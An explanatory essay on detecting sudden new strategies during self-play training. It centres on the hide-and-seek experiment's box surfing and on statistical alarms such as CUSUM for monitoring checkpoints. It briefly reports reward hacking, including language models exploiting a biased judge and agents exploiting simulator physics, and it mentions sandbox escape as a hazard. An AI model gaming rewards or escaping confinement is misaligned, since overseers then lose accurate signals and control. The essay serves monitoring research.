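# Detecting unanticipated capability jumps during open-ended and self-play training

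## Background: sudden new strategies and what it takes to detect them

A capability jump occurs when a machine-learning system develops, within a short stretch of training, a strategy or skill different in kind from those it had before. Such jumps are hard to foresee in self-play and open-ended training because nobody writes down in advance everything the system will have to learn. In self-play, the system's opponents, partners or task-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself. Open-ended training has no fixed final task, and new problems keep arising from opponents, generated environments or the system's own proposals. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. They thought the fourth stage of strategy was the last and were surprised to see two more. That simulation could not hurt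 anybody, but for runs that could, the practical question is which measurements taken during training would reveal such a strategy in time.

### Learning from reward

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning describes the field as the study of "agents and how they learn by trial and error". The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a chess program, the controller of a robot arm, or a language model carrying out a job on a computer. The environment is the world it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a rule written by the designers turns the outcome into a number, called the reward.

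For example, an agent in a small simulated maze might observe the squares around it, move in four directions, and get a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. Each attempt, called an episode, runs from the starting square to the exit or to a limit of 200 steps. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, usually written $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which can be treated here as a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

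At the start those numbers are random and the agent wanders. Training runs a batch of episodes, adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high returns more probable, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. The designers specify a reward but no route to it, and training strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, including behaviour they did not intend (usually called reward hacking).

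An agent's parameters hold what it has learned, so developers can save the agent by saving its parameters. A copy saved at one point in training is called a checkpoint. Developers can test a checkpoint without disturbing the run, and researchers can later use a series of them to work out when a skill appeared.

### Self-play, autocurricula and ratings

An agent that has found the shortest way out of a maze has nothing left to learn there. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same point with a single player who places black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best plan, which is to line the edge, the game is exhausted. Adding a second player with white stones turns it into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Each side's improvement changes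 the problem the other side faces. Leibo and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, "a self-generated sequence of challenges". The competing agents create tasks for each other as they adapt, whereas a researcher chooses the tasks in an ordinary curriculum.

Self-play is the simplest way to start one, and it keeps the opponent about as strong as the learner. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the places where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise. But it does not guarantee steady improvement. Some games are non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and training in them can go round in circles. An agent can also forget how to beat an old strategy, which then becomes effective again. For this reason, as Leibo and colleagues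 note, successful self-play systems generally train against a large and varied stock of past policies as well as the latest one. When play changes, anyone watching the run therefore also has to work out whether the strategy is new or an old one has come back.

In a symmetric game an agent playing an exact copy of itself scores one half on average, whether it is a beginner or a champion. To see progress, developers play checkpoints against one another and rate them. A common scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

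$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where the expected score means the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Suppose today's checkpoint has a rating of 1,700 and last week's has 1,500. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. If today's checkpoint scores better than 76% in their match, its rating goes up in proportion to the excess and last week's goes down.

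The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every checkpoint's rating would not change any prediction. An Elo rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the other ratings in its pool. Measuring absolute progress requires a reference opponent that does not change during training.

### Sudden, unanticipated, hazardous

Research on large language models often uses the word "emergent" for three different properties. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions, one of which combines the sharpness of a change with its unpredictability. Wei and colleagues, whose definition *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, and conclude that nobody can therefore predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. That is a fair point about extrapolation,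 but people may still have anticipated the ability in other ways. These definitions concern growing models rather than a single training run, but the same properties are easy to confuse when describing a run, and invented cases help to distinguish them.

Suppose designers put a key and a locked door in a maze, intending the agent to learn to use the key. For a million episodes it fails to. Then one lucky episode earns a reward, and within a few thousand more the success rate rises from zero to 90%. The change is sudden, but it is expected and harmless.

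A simulated robot learning to walk might lean a fraction of a degree further at every checkpoint over a month of training, until it moves by hopping sideways. This strategy would be unanticipated, but it would have developed gradually and would pose no danger.

Suppose a company trains an agent to break into computer systems, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Its success rate on realistic targets rises by about a percentage point a week, as the company forecast. The progress is neither sudden nor unexpected, but by the end of the year the agent could do serious damage if misused.

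A capability jump, as defined above, is sudden and different in kind, but it may or may not be anticipated or dangerous. Whether it was anticipated depends on what the developers expected, which the run's statistics don't record and which can be established later only if the developers wrote down their expectations beforehand. Whether it is dangerous depends on what the strategy could do and where. For example, escaping a simulated room and escaping the software sandbox that confines an agent may take similar ingenuity but have very different consequences.

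Suddenness depends on what is measured, although it looks like the most objective of the three. A claim that something was sudden is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity that jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that a smooth overall training curve can hide abrupt changes in single abilities, since many small jumps at different times average out. It also describes the reverse case, in which behaviour changes abruptly while the mechanism behind it forms gradually inside the network.

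### What a detector must deliver

Statisticians have studied a clean version of the problem for decades under the name of quickest change detection. Measurements arrive one at a time; at some unknown moment the process generating them changes; an observer has to raise an alarm as soon as possible afterwards without raising too many before. In the example that opens the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the measurements scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and from the 500th onwards they scatter around 0.1. The eye sees nothing in the plot. A procedure called CUSUM does better by keeping a running total:

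$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right)$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probability densities before and after the change. Each measurement $X_n$ raises the total if $f_1$ fits it better and lowers the total if $f_0$ does. In this example, a measurement *x* contributes 0.1*x* − 0.005. The total stays near zero before the change and tends to climb afterward, and an alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold.

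With the threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 measurements after the change. That was lucky, because the total climbs by only 0.005 per measurement on average after the change, and a delay of roughly 200 would be more typical. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would already have set off a false alarm at measurement 112. Every detector has to trade speed against false alarms, and a better threshold does not remove that tradeoff.

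Long runs make it harsher. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, set two requirements that suit a training run: a cap $\delta_F$ on the probability of any false alarm during the whole run, and a latency, the delay that the detector exceeds only with some small probability. CUSUM with a constant threshold fails the first requirement, because the chance of at least one false alarm approaches certainty as the run lengthens. A threshold that rises with the logarithm of elapsed time repairs this, at a price in latency. They also prove a floor that no detector can beat. For a run of *T* measurements its leading terms are

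$$\frac{\ln T + \ln(1/\delta_F)}{K}$$

where *K* expresses how different the measurements look after the change. For the shift of 0.1 in the example, *K* is 0.01, and a run of 10,000 measurements with a 5% cap on false alarms gives a floor of about 1,200 measurements. For a shift of one full standard deviation *K* is 1, and the floor is about 12. A measurement on which the new strategy leaves a mark ten times as large thus allows an alarm a hundred times as fast. No refinement of the alarm rule can buy that much, which is a good reason to spend the effort on choosing what to measure.

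A detector used during training needs sensitivity, which is a high probability of raising the alarm at all when a new strategy appears. It also needs few false alarms over the whole run, or the staff will learn to ignore it. The detection delay, which is the training time between the first regular use of the new strategy and the alarm, should be short. The alarm also has to leave enough time to act, which a short delay does not ensure. If a strategy is dangerous from its first regular use, an alarm at that moment is already late, and only a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the strategy is in regular use, would help.

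Responding to a sudden change also takes preparation. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers decide in advance what range is acceptable for a quantity and what they will do if it leaves that range. Developers then monitor the quantity at each checkpoint, intervene if there is a breach (for example, by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint), and test again. No published system runs the whole loop at scale.

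The statistical theory assumes that data are steady before the change, but everything in a training run drifts constantly because the agent is learning, so a detector has to tell a jump from ordinary improvement. CUSUM also needs a description of the data after the change, which training does not supply. Huang and Veeravalli treat the case where neither description is known, but their detector has to learn what is normal from an initial stretch of data, and it reacts only if the average of the chosen measurement moves. Finding a change in a finished record is also easier than catching it live, and Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of early warning from inside networks are retrospective, because researchers knew what had emerged and looked back for its traces.

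### Why a test for a named skill is not enough

Suppose developers train an agent in a simulated warehouse and test each checkpoint on stacking, carrying and route-finding. During training, the agent discovers that ramming a certain shelf opens a locked door. All three scores stay flat because the skills they measure haven't changed. The developers can write a test for the trick only after somebody notices it. They can then do so easily, and running the test on saved checkpoints will date the discovery precisely.

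Even a good test for a named skill measures only that skill, so it detects a new strategy only when the strategy happens to affect the score. For example, if the open door shortens deliveries, the carrying score may rise, but the developers would still have to find out what had changed. A hundred tests would catch more such side effects than three, but they would still cover only skills that people had imagined. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this when they propose tests for skills that "we believe our agents may eventually learn". They also expect that simply watching the agents will become intractable as environments grow. Detecting an unnamed strategy therefore requires a measurement that does not depend on naming the strategy first, and a person or program to work out what the measurement has detected.

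### The kinds of measurement

Developers can draw on seven broad kinds, and real monitoring usually mixes them.

- Scores are the figures that training produces anyway or that matches between checkpoints supply, such as reward, win rate and Elo rating.
- A behavioural statistic is a number computed from what agents do in an episode, for instance how far boxes move or how often a door opens.
- In a transfer test, developers give a checkpoint a separate task, often after brief further training, to measure one skill.
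- An invariant check is an automatic test for events that the designers believe should never happen, such as an agent turning up outside the walls of its maze.
- Internal measures come from the network itself, as with a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one concept from the network's internal activity.
- Novelty measures compare what an agent does now with a store of what agents did before, and put a number on the difference.
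- In a review of transcripts, people or other AI models read the record of an episode, including anything a language model wrote along the way, and flag what looks strange.

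## Hide-and-seek: six strategies and the curves that recorded them

Baker and colleagues used three of these kinds of measurement on their hide-and-seek agents: scores, behavioural statistics and transfer tests. They published the curves from three separate training runs and said which strategies they had not expected, and other groups have since rerun versions of the game. We can therefore ask which curves moved when each strategy appeared, and whether anyone could have recognised the strategy from those curves.

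### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, turn, grab and drag nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. The hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the arena.

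At each step after the preparation phase, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An episode has 144 scoring steps, so an agent's return lies between −144 and +144, apart from a penalty for straying far outside the play area. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the arena had no edge in early builds, and that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Agents earn nothing for touching boxes or ramps, so training reinforces using them only when this helps hiders stay out of sight or seekers see them.

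### Six strategies

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters. During the preparation phase they dragged boxes together, or up against walls, and locked them so that the seekers could not pull them away. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump over. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

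The team had assumed that this ramp defence, the fourth stage, was the last. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the strategies until then had surprised them. After roughly another 270 million episodes, at about 380 million in total (Quanta Magazine gives almost 390 million), the seekers developed the next new strategy, which the team called box surfing.

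Hiders can lock a ramp in place, but seekers can still climb it, which makes box surfing possible. The boxes are too tall to climb unaided, so a seeker moves an unlocked box to the locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then rides the box to the shelter and looks over the wall. It can ride the box because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator lets them do so even when they are not touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box under its feet and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it. A person standing on a crate could not do this because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

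The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Baker and colleagues give no figure for when this surf defence emerged, but Quanta Magazine puts it at 458 million episodes.

Everything box surfing requires was in the game from the first episode. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), whose first author also worked on the original experiment, explains that finding a new skill in hide-and-seek depends on an agent happening to handle an object in a way that gives it an advantage. Box surfing needs several such accidents in the right order. It also offered the seekers little while they could still push a ramp to the shelter, which is much simpler. Both facts probably delayed box surfing, though nobody has tested by how much.

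The time between new strategies varied widely. Baker and colleagues report that their standard configuration took 34 hours to play 132.3 million episodes. At that pace, ramp defence followed ramp use by about two and a half hours, and box surfing followed ramp defence by nearly three days. Baker told Inverse, an online magazine, that all the games took less than five days, and that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge". If the run had been stopped after two days, when the agents appeared to have finished developing strategies, it would have shown only four of the six.

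### What the curves recorded

The team plotted the hiders' reward alongside the furthest distance any box or ramp moved and the number of each that ended up locked. They computed these object statistics for both the preparation phase and the whole episode. The table shows how each strategy affected the two sets of curves.

| Strategy | Episodes so far | Hiders' reward | Object statistic that the strategy affects |
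| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | from the start | falls | none in particular |
| Shelters | 25 million | rises | boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | 100 million | falls | ramp movement over the episode |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | rises | ramps moved and locked during preparation |
| Box surfing | 380 million | falls | box movement, slightly |
| Surf defence | 458 million | continues to fall | boxes locked during preparation |

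The reward goes up and down as the lead switches between hiders and seekers. Kanitscheider and Edwards saw the same alternation in their own version of the game and decided that reward fluctuates too heavily to measure progress directly. A single value cannot identify a strategy, because the hiders might average 20 points both when everybody is running about in the open and when the seekers are halfway through learning to use ramps.

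Reward also does not have to change direction when a skill appears. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that reward for the hiders kept falling after they discovered surf defence, probably because a team of one or two hiders often does not have time to lock every box. Someone watching for a rise in the hiders' reward would have missed the discovery.

Box and ramp statistics worked much better for the strategies the team expected. When shelters appeared, the hiders moved and locked far more boxes during preparation. Ramp use and ramp defence both make ramps travel further, but measuring the preparation phase separately distinguishes them, because the seekers are frozen then and only hiders can move ramps. Kanitscheider and Edwards later detected the two strategies automatically, taking a rise in overall ramp movement as the sign of ramp use and a rise during preparation as the sign of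 ramp defence.

Box surfing, the first truly unexpected strategy, produced only a slight rise in box movement. This is probably because the team's statistic measures only the box that moved furthest, and hiders had already been dragging boxes across the arena for hundreds of millions of episodes. If a hider has dragged one box six metres, a seeker who surfs five metres on another doesn't change the maximum.

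A shift that small takes a long time to confirm, as Huang and Veeravalli's bound implies. A developer who confirmed it would still have had to find its cause, because hiders fetching boxes from further away would produce the same curve.

Counting the seekers' box movements separately from the hiders' would probably have helped reveal surfing, because seekers had had little use for boxes before. Recording how long seekers spent moving above floor level would probably have helped too. Neither measure is hard to program or requires anyone to have anticipated surfing. But both are much easier to suggest now than in 2019, when the team tracked the obvious things.

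The published plots also look clearer than they would have during training, because they label the six stages. A reader who knows where box surfing begins can find the small bend there. Baker and colleagues do not point to any measurement that changed before box surfing began, so the curves can show how recognisable a strategy is once it has appeared, but they give no evidence that it could have been predicted.

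### The team's own doubts about its measurements

Baker and colleagues found all of these measurements unsatisfactory for evaluating their agents. They argued that reward was ambiguous because a flat curve can mean either that both teams are improving at the same rate or that both have stopped improving.

Ratings such as Elo, or TrueSkill, a similar system that can handle teams, are better at showing whether new versions beat old ones, but they do not show why. If a new checkpoint of the seekers gains 50 points against last week's hiders, the seekers may have invented box surfing, or they may just have become quicker at pushing ramps. The rating is the same in both cases, so a developer looking for unforeseen strategies cannot tell from it which one happened.

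They criticized object statistics partly for leaving out information. Total movement, for instance, does not include direction, so pulling a ramp towards a shelter and pulling it away can produce the same number. They also expected that designing enough of these statistics would become difficult and costly as environments grew.

For comparison, the team trained some agents without the hide-and-seek objective, rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had seldom visited. These agents also moved objects, but in what OpenAI's post on the experiment calls a "seemingly undirected fashion". This is another reason for caution, because boxes can travel a long way without any strategy behind the movement.

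How much these doubts matter depends on what the object statistics are used for. They were good enough to date the arrival of shelters, ramp use and ramp defence, and Kanitscheider and Edwards based a study on two of them. They had only one real test in this experiment as a way to notice something nobody had in mind, and they nearly failed it. Baker and colleagues proposed five skill tests as a better method, though these have the limits of any test for a named skill.

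The value function, which is trained alongside the policy and estimates the return an agent can expect from its current situation, may provide a more general signal. Kanitscheider and Edwards noticed that when a new skill emerged in hide-and-seek, these estimates shifted rapidly in most situations, whereas the agents' action probabilities often changed substantially only at a few key moments, such as when a hider or seeker picked up a ramp. A shift in the value estimates would be visible across most of an episode, and researchers wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether to track boxes, ramps or something else.

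The observation is anecdotal. Kanitscheider and Edwards used value functions to choose layouts for training and did not test them as an alarm. In a separate maze task, they found that one of their signals, the error in the value function's predictions, responded to randomness that offered nothing to learn. A second signal, the disagreement between two value functions trained side by side, was much more robust to this randomness. Even a reliable alarm would show only that the agents' prospects had changed, and developers would still have to find out why.

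### What decides how many strategies appear

In the full version of the game, features such as team size, the number of boxes and the position of the walls vary from one episode to the next. Baker and colleagues report in their appendix that fewer of the six stages emerged as they removed this variation.

Kanitscheider and Edwards explain that environments are usually randomised in this way because a wide range of them may include a small fraction where a new skill is easy to find. For example, a ramp might start beside a wall with a hider behind it, so that a seeker who climbs the ramp by chance is rewarded at once. Once the seekers have learned the skill there, they can practise it in harder layouts. If all the layouts are alike and none makes the skill easy to find, the seekers may never discover it.

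Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update to the agents' parameters, also mattered. The standard configuration used batches of 64,000 sequences, each ten time steps long. With batches of 32,000 or more, agents needed a similar number of episodes to reach ramp defence, but larger batches got them there in fewer hours. OpenAI reports that agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached ramp defence within their allotted episodes.

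A small pilot run that levels off is weak evidence about what a large run will find. In a pilot with small batches, the agents would have stalled before learning ramp defence, and the developers could easily have blamed the environment, even though the same environment later produced box surfing.

Chance also affects which strategies agents find. Kanitscheider and Edwards trained agents on a simplified game with two hiders, two seekers, one ramp and a single room in the corner of the arena. They repeated each condition at least eight times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during a run. With layouts drawn uniformly at random, 60% of the runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence.

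They had widened the arena from 6 metres to 9 to make discovery harder, so the original game may well have been more dependable. The percentages also rest on few runs. Still, they show that a few runs can't rule out much. If a strategy appears in a quarter of runs, the chance that it appears in none of three independent runs is 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten runs, the chance is still about 6%.

Kanitscheider and Edwards added a second learning system, called a teacher, which chose where the boxes and the ramp started. When they rewarded the teacher for finding layouts in which the value function predicted badly, every run reached both ramp use and ramp defence. A strategy that had appeared in a quarter of runs became nearly certain, although the rules of the game and the agents' own reward had not changed.

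Averaging over several runs can hide these changes in strategy. When only some runs find ramp defence, the mean curve for ramp movement levels off at an intermediate value that may not match any of them. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting each of their three runs as a dotted line behind the mean. Live monitoring should also track each run separately, since an alarm on the average would respond weakly to a jump in one run.

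### An earlier run as a guide to the next

Developers about to start a large run usually have records of smaller or older ones, from which they can learn which statistics change with which strategies. That knowledge seems to last. Ramp movement during preparation was as useful to Kanitscheider and Edwards as it had been to the original team. Timings are much less dependable. Even within a single paper, Baker and colleagues place ramp defence at about 110 million episodes in their account of the six stages and at 132.3 million in their measurements of training speed.

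In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) came closest to repeating the original experiment. They tested their system for large-scale reinforcement learning on hide-and-seek, using the same environment, network and training settings as in 2019. Their agents went through the same sequence of strategies up to ramp defence. In the fastest configuration, they reached that stage up to five times sooner in wall-clock time and needed fewer interactions with the environment. Mei and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their system being less likely to train on experience from outdated versions of the agents. When they doubled the size of the playground, the agents took almost twice as long with the same computing resources.

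The replication is good evidence that the early strategies emerge in a repeatable order, but it does not extend to box surfing. Mei and colleagues describe the 2019 result as having four stages, and they used the arrival of ramp defence as their end point. For the larger playground, they tracked progress by the number of ramps locked during preparation, which is an excellent measure of ramp defence but could hardly detect a seeker riding a box. A developer who took that study as the record of the game would choose measurements and a stopping point that left out box surfing, which the original team had failed to foresee.

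The old timetable is not useful for a different kind of learner. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained AI model. The agents see the arena through generated images and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they write down lessons for the next round. The hider built a shelter by round 4, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50 games.

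*AgentGarten* rightly warns against treating this as a direct comparison of efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random parameters and had to discover that objects could be useful at all, whereas a pretrained model starts with a good deal of knowledge about ramps and walls. The difference in speed still matters for monitoring, whatever its cause. The 75 million episodes between shelters and ramp use would have given the original team about 19 hours to notice the first strategy and prepare for the next, while six rounds of five games leave room for very few measurements.

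Changing the objective can produce strategies with no counterpart in the earlier run. Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner, which completely surprised the team, even though they knew these agents and this simulator well by then. They had seen plenty of barricades and might have expected the hiders to build one around the food.

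Statistics carried over from the main game might not have revealed the new behavior, in which hiders use boxes to shut the seekers in. Hiders also move and lock boxes during the preparation phase when they build a shelter for themselves, so the totals could look much the same. To distinguish the two, a developer would need to record where the boxes ended up and who was inside.

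## Hide-and-seek replayed: skill tests, test intervals and alarms

Baker and colleagues built their five skill tests from the same kinds of boxes, ramps and walls as the game, and gave them to agents from each of the six stages of strategy. A developer could run such tests during training, alongside an automatic alarm on the object statistics. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what each would have detected in 2019 and how late.

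### The five tests

Each test involves a single agent. The first three measure memory and navigation, and the last two measure the handling of objects.

- In Object Counting, the agent is stuck in one place while six boxes slide to the left or right and disappear behind walls. Long afterwards, it has to predict how many went left.
- In Lock and Return, the agent searches six connected rooms for one box, locks it and goes back to where it started.
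- In Sequential Lock, the agent has to lock four boxes in an order that it can discover only by trying. The boxes are spread over three rooms with no doors, so it needs ramps to get from one room to another.
- In Construction from Blueprint, the agent has to place a box on each of one to four marked sites.
- In Shelter Construction, the agent has to surround a cylinder with boxes. The simulator traces 100 straight lines from the edges of the room towards the cylinder, and the agent loses reward for each one that gets through.

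In four of these tests, the team reset the last layer of the agent's network to random numbers, trained the agent on the new task, and recorded how fast it learned and how well it did in the end. They compared it with an agent that started from random parameters and with one they had trained only to explore. For Object Counting, they instead froze the policy and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the agent's memory, so this test is a kind of probe.

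Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison agents on Lock and Return, Sequential Lock, and Construction from Blueprint. On Object Counting they did slightly worse than the explorers. On Shelter Construction they reached the same final reward as agents starting from random parameters but took slightly longer, even though building shelters was the first thing hiders had learned to do with boxes.

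### Scores at the six stages

The results by stage are more relevant to monitoring. Lock and Return scores rose at every stage, and the stage-six policy did 20% better than the stage-one policy. That averages less than 4% for each of the five changes of strategy. The team repeated each measurement only three times, so a developer would have had trouble distinguishing one such gain from chance. Steady improvement in memory is also little help in telling when the agents changed strategy.

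The policy from stage one, when the agents only ran and chased, scored far higher on Object Counting than all the later policies and the comparison agents. A developer who used this score to measure general ability would have concluded that the agents were getting worse while they were learning to use tools.

Scores on the two manipulation tests had little relation to the stages. The stage-one policy, from before any agent used a tool, did about as well as the others. This is the most disappointing result, because the change between stages was in tool use. One likely reason is that neither test includes a ramp. The third, fourth and fifth strategies all involve ramps, so agents had no chance to show whether they had mastered them.

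Baker and colleagues offer a different explanation. They conjecture that the features the network had learned, such as a good internal record of where things are, carried over to the new tasks, but that skills such as dragging a box into position were too entangled with the rest of the game to be reused. The design of the tests makes this plausible. In the game, a hider builds during the preparation phase and often has teammates, but in the tests the network receives zeros in place of its usual information about both. A hider that has learned to build only under the game's conditions may have no cue to start.

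The further training probably also hid some differences. Even an untrained agent can learn to build a shelter with enough practice, so final scores tend to converge. Resetting the last layer may erase part of what the checkpoint had learned about turning perceptions into actions.

### Testing without retraining

A direct test avoids both problems by putting the checkpoint into a prepared situation and recording what it does. Baker and colleagues ran a similar test of their finished agents on unfamiliar games, with four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, so the agents could evidently play altered versions of the game without more training.

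To detect ramp use, a developer could start episodes with a hider inside a closed shelter and an unlocked ramp outside, then count how often the seekers get in. Before the third stage, they should almost always fail. The test would take minutes and would measure what the seekers can do now rather than how quickly they could learn to use ramps.

Direct testing works only for tasks that the agent already has a reason to perform. Hide-and-seek agents have never been rewarded for putting boxes on marked sites, and their network has no input for such sites (the team had to add one for Construction from Blueprint). Testing them directly on that task would give a score near zero at every stage. Even in a familiar game, a low score may mean only that the starting position confused the agent.

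Direct tests can also specify an outcome and leave the method open. Suppose the developer had locked both ramps before the episode started, expecting the seekers to fail. At around 380 million episodes the seekers would have begun to succeed, and the developer would have known that something was wrong without having thought of box surfing. But surfing requires a spare unlocked box, so a developer who used every box for the shelter would have seen no successes.

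### How often to test

The standard configuration played about 3.9 million episodes an hour. The table converts the gaps between strategies into hours at that rate, using Quanta Magazine's figure for surf defence.

| New strategy | Episodes since the previous one began | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shelters | 25 million | 6.4 |
| Ramp use | 75 million | 19 |
| Ramp defence | 10 million | 2.6 |
| Box surfing | 270 million | 69 |
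| Surf defence | 78 million | 20 |

Suppose the team had tested a checkpoint every 50 million episodes, or about every 13 hours. The first test would have detected shelters about six hours after they appeared. The second, at 100 million episodes, would have coincided with the start of ramp use and might have missed it. By the third, the hiders would already have been locking ramps away for 40 million episodes. If ramp use had started just after the second test, the seekers would have learned to use ramps and the hiders to lock them away before the next test. If a strategy is effective for 10 million episodes, there is only a 20% chance that a test falls within that period.

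The team would have found nothing new in the next four tests, from 200 to 350 million episodes, and might reasonably have decided to test half as often. The next test would then have come at 450 million episodes, 18 hours after box surfing began and only two hours before the hiders' response. On the original schedule, a test would have come about five hours after box surfing began.

The team would have had to test at least every 2.6 hours to be sure of one test during the 10 million episodes between ramp use and ramp defence, which makes 45 tests by the time of surf defence. Running all five transfer tests three times at each point would require training classifiers and retraining agents 675 times in total, or slightly fewer if some tests needed fewer repeats. The worst-case delay is the interval between tests plus the time it takes to run one and read the results. If retraining took three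 hours, the hiders would have found the ramp defence before anybody saw the score.

The expected time of a new strategy is seldom reliable enough to schedule extra tests around, although doing so would save effort. Baker and colleagues' two figures for when ramp defence appears differ by more than twice the length of the gap in which the tests would have to fall.

Language models show similar variation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model using another model as a judge. In each run, they gave the judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six runs, starting at step 68 in the earliest case and step 478 in the latest.

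*SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on programming exercises, found that the onset of reward hacking depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat. Its simulator predicts the onset without running the training, with a median error of 11.3%. For box surfing, an error of that size would be about 43 million episodes. Such predictions would help a developer decide when to test, but only for a behaviour that someone already knows how to detect.

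Object statistics don't have this scheduling problem, because the simulator can record them in every episode with almost no extra compute. Frequent records also make a curve easier to interpret. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods could predict the rest of a training curve from its first fifth. All of them lost most of their accuracy on runs with sparse logs. It therefore makes sense to record low-compute statistics continuously and use an alarm on them to decide when to run a test that needs more compute.

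### An alarm for box movement

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) can provide that alarm. In its common practical form, which is simpler than the likelihood form, the developer chooses only the size of shift worth detecting:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n - k), \qquad z_n = \frac{x_n - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest measurement, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation during a normal period. Subtracting the allowance *k* each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the size, in standard deviations, of the shift to be detected. For normally distributed data with a shift of one standard deviation, this gives exactly the likelihood form. The alarm goes off when $S_n$ exceeds a threshold *h*.

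In this invented example, box movement averages 6.0 metres during the quiet stretch, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres between measurements. The developer sets *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and the seekers start surfing just before the sixth measurement.

| Measurement | Box movement (m) | $z_n$ | $S_n$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
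| 5 | 5.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at measurement 14, the ninth since the change. No single value looks alarming, since the highest is only two standard deviations above the mean. With one measurement every 5 million episodes, nine take about 12 hours, well within the 20 hours before surf defence. A threshold of 3 would have raised the alarm four measurements earlier but would also cause more false alarms.

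With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a CUSUM chart that monitors both rises and falls averages 465 measurements between false alarms, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, compares this chart with a simple rule that flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. CUSUM takes an average of 10.4 measurements to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the simple rule takes 44. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the averages are 38 and 155. The simple rule also produces slightly more frequent false alarms, averaging one every 370 measurements.

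These averages assume independent measurements and a steady mean, which are rare in training. If hiders gradually got better at fetching boxes and box movement rose by one centimetre per measurement as a result, the alarm in this example would go off at the 24th measurement, even without any random fluctuation or new strategy.

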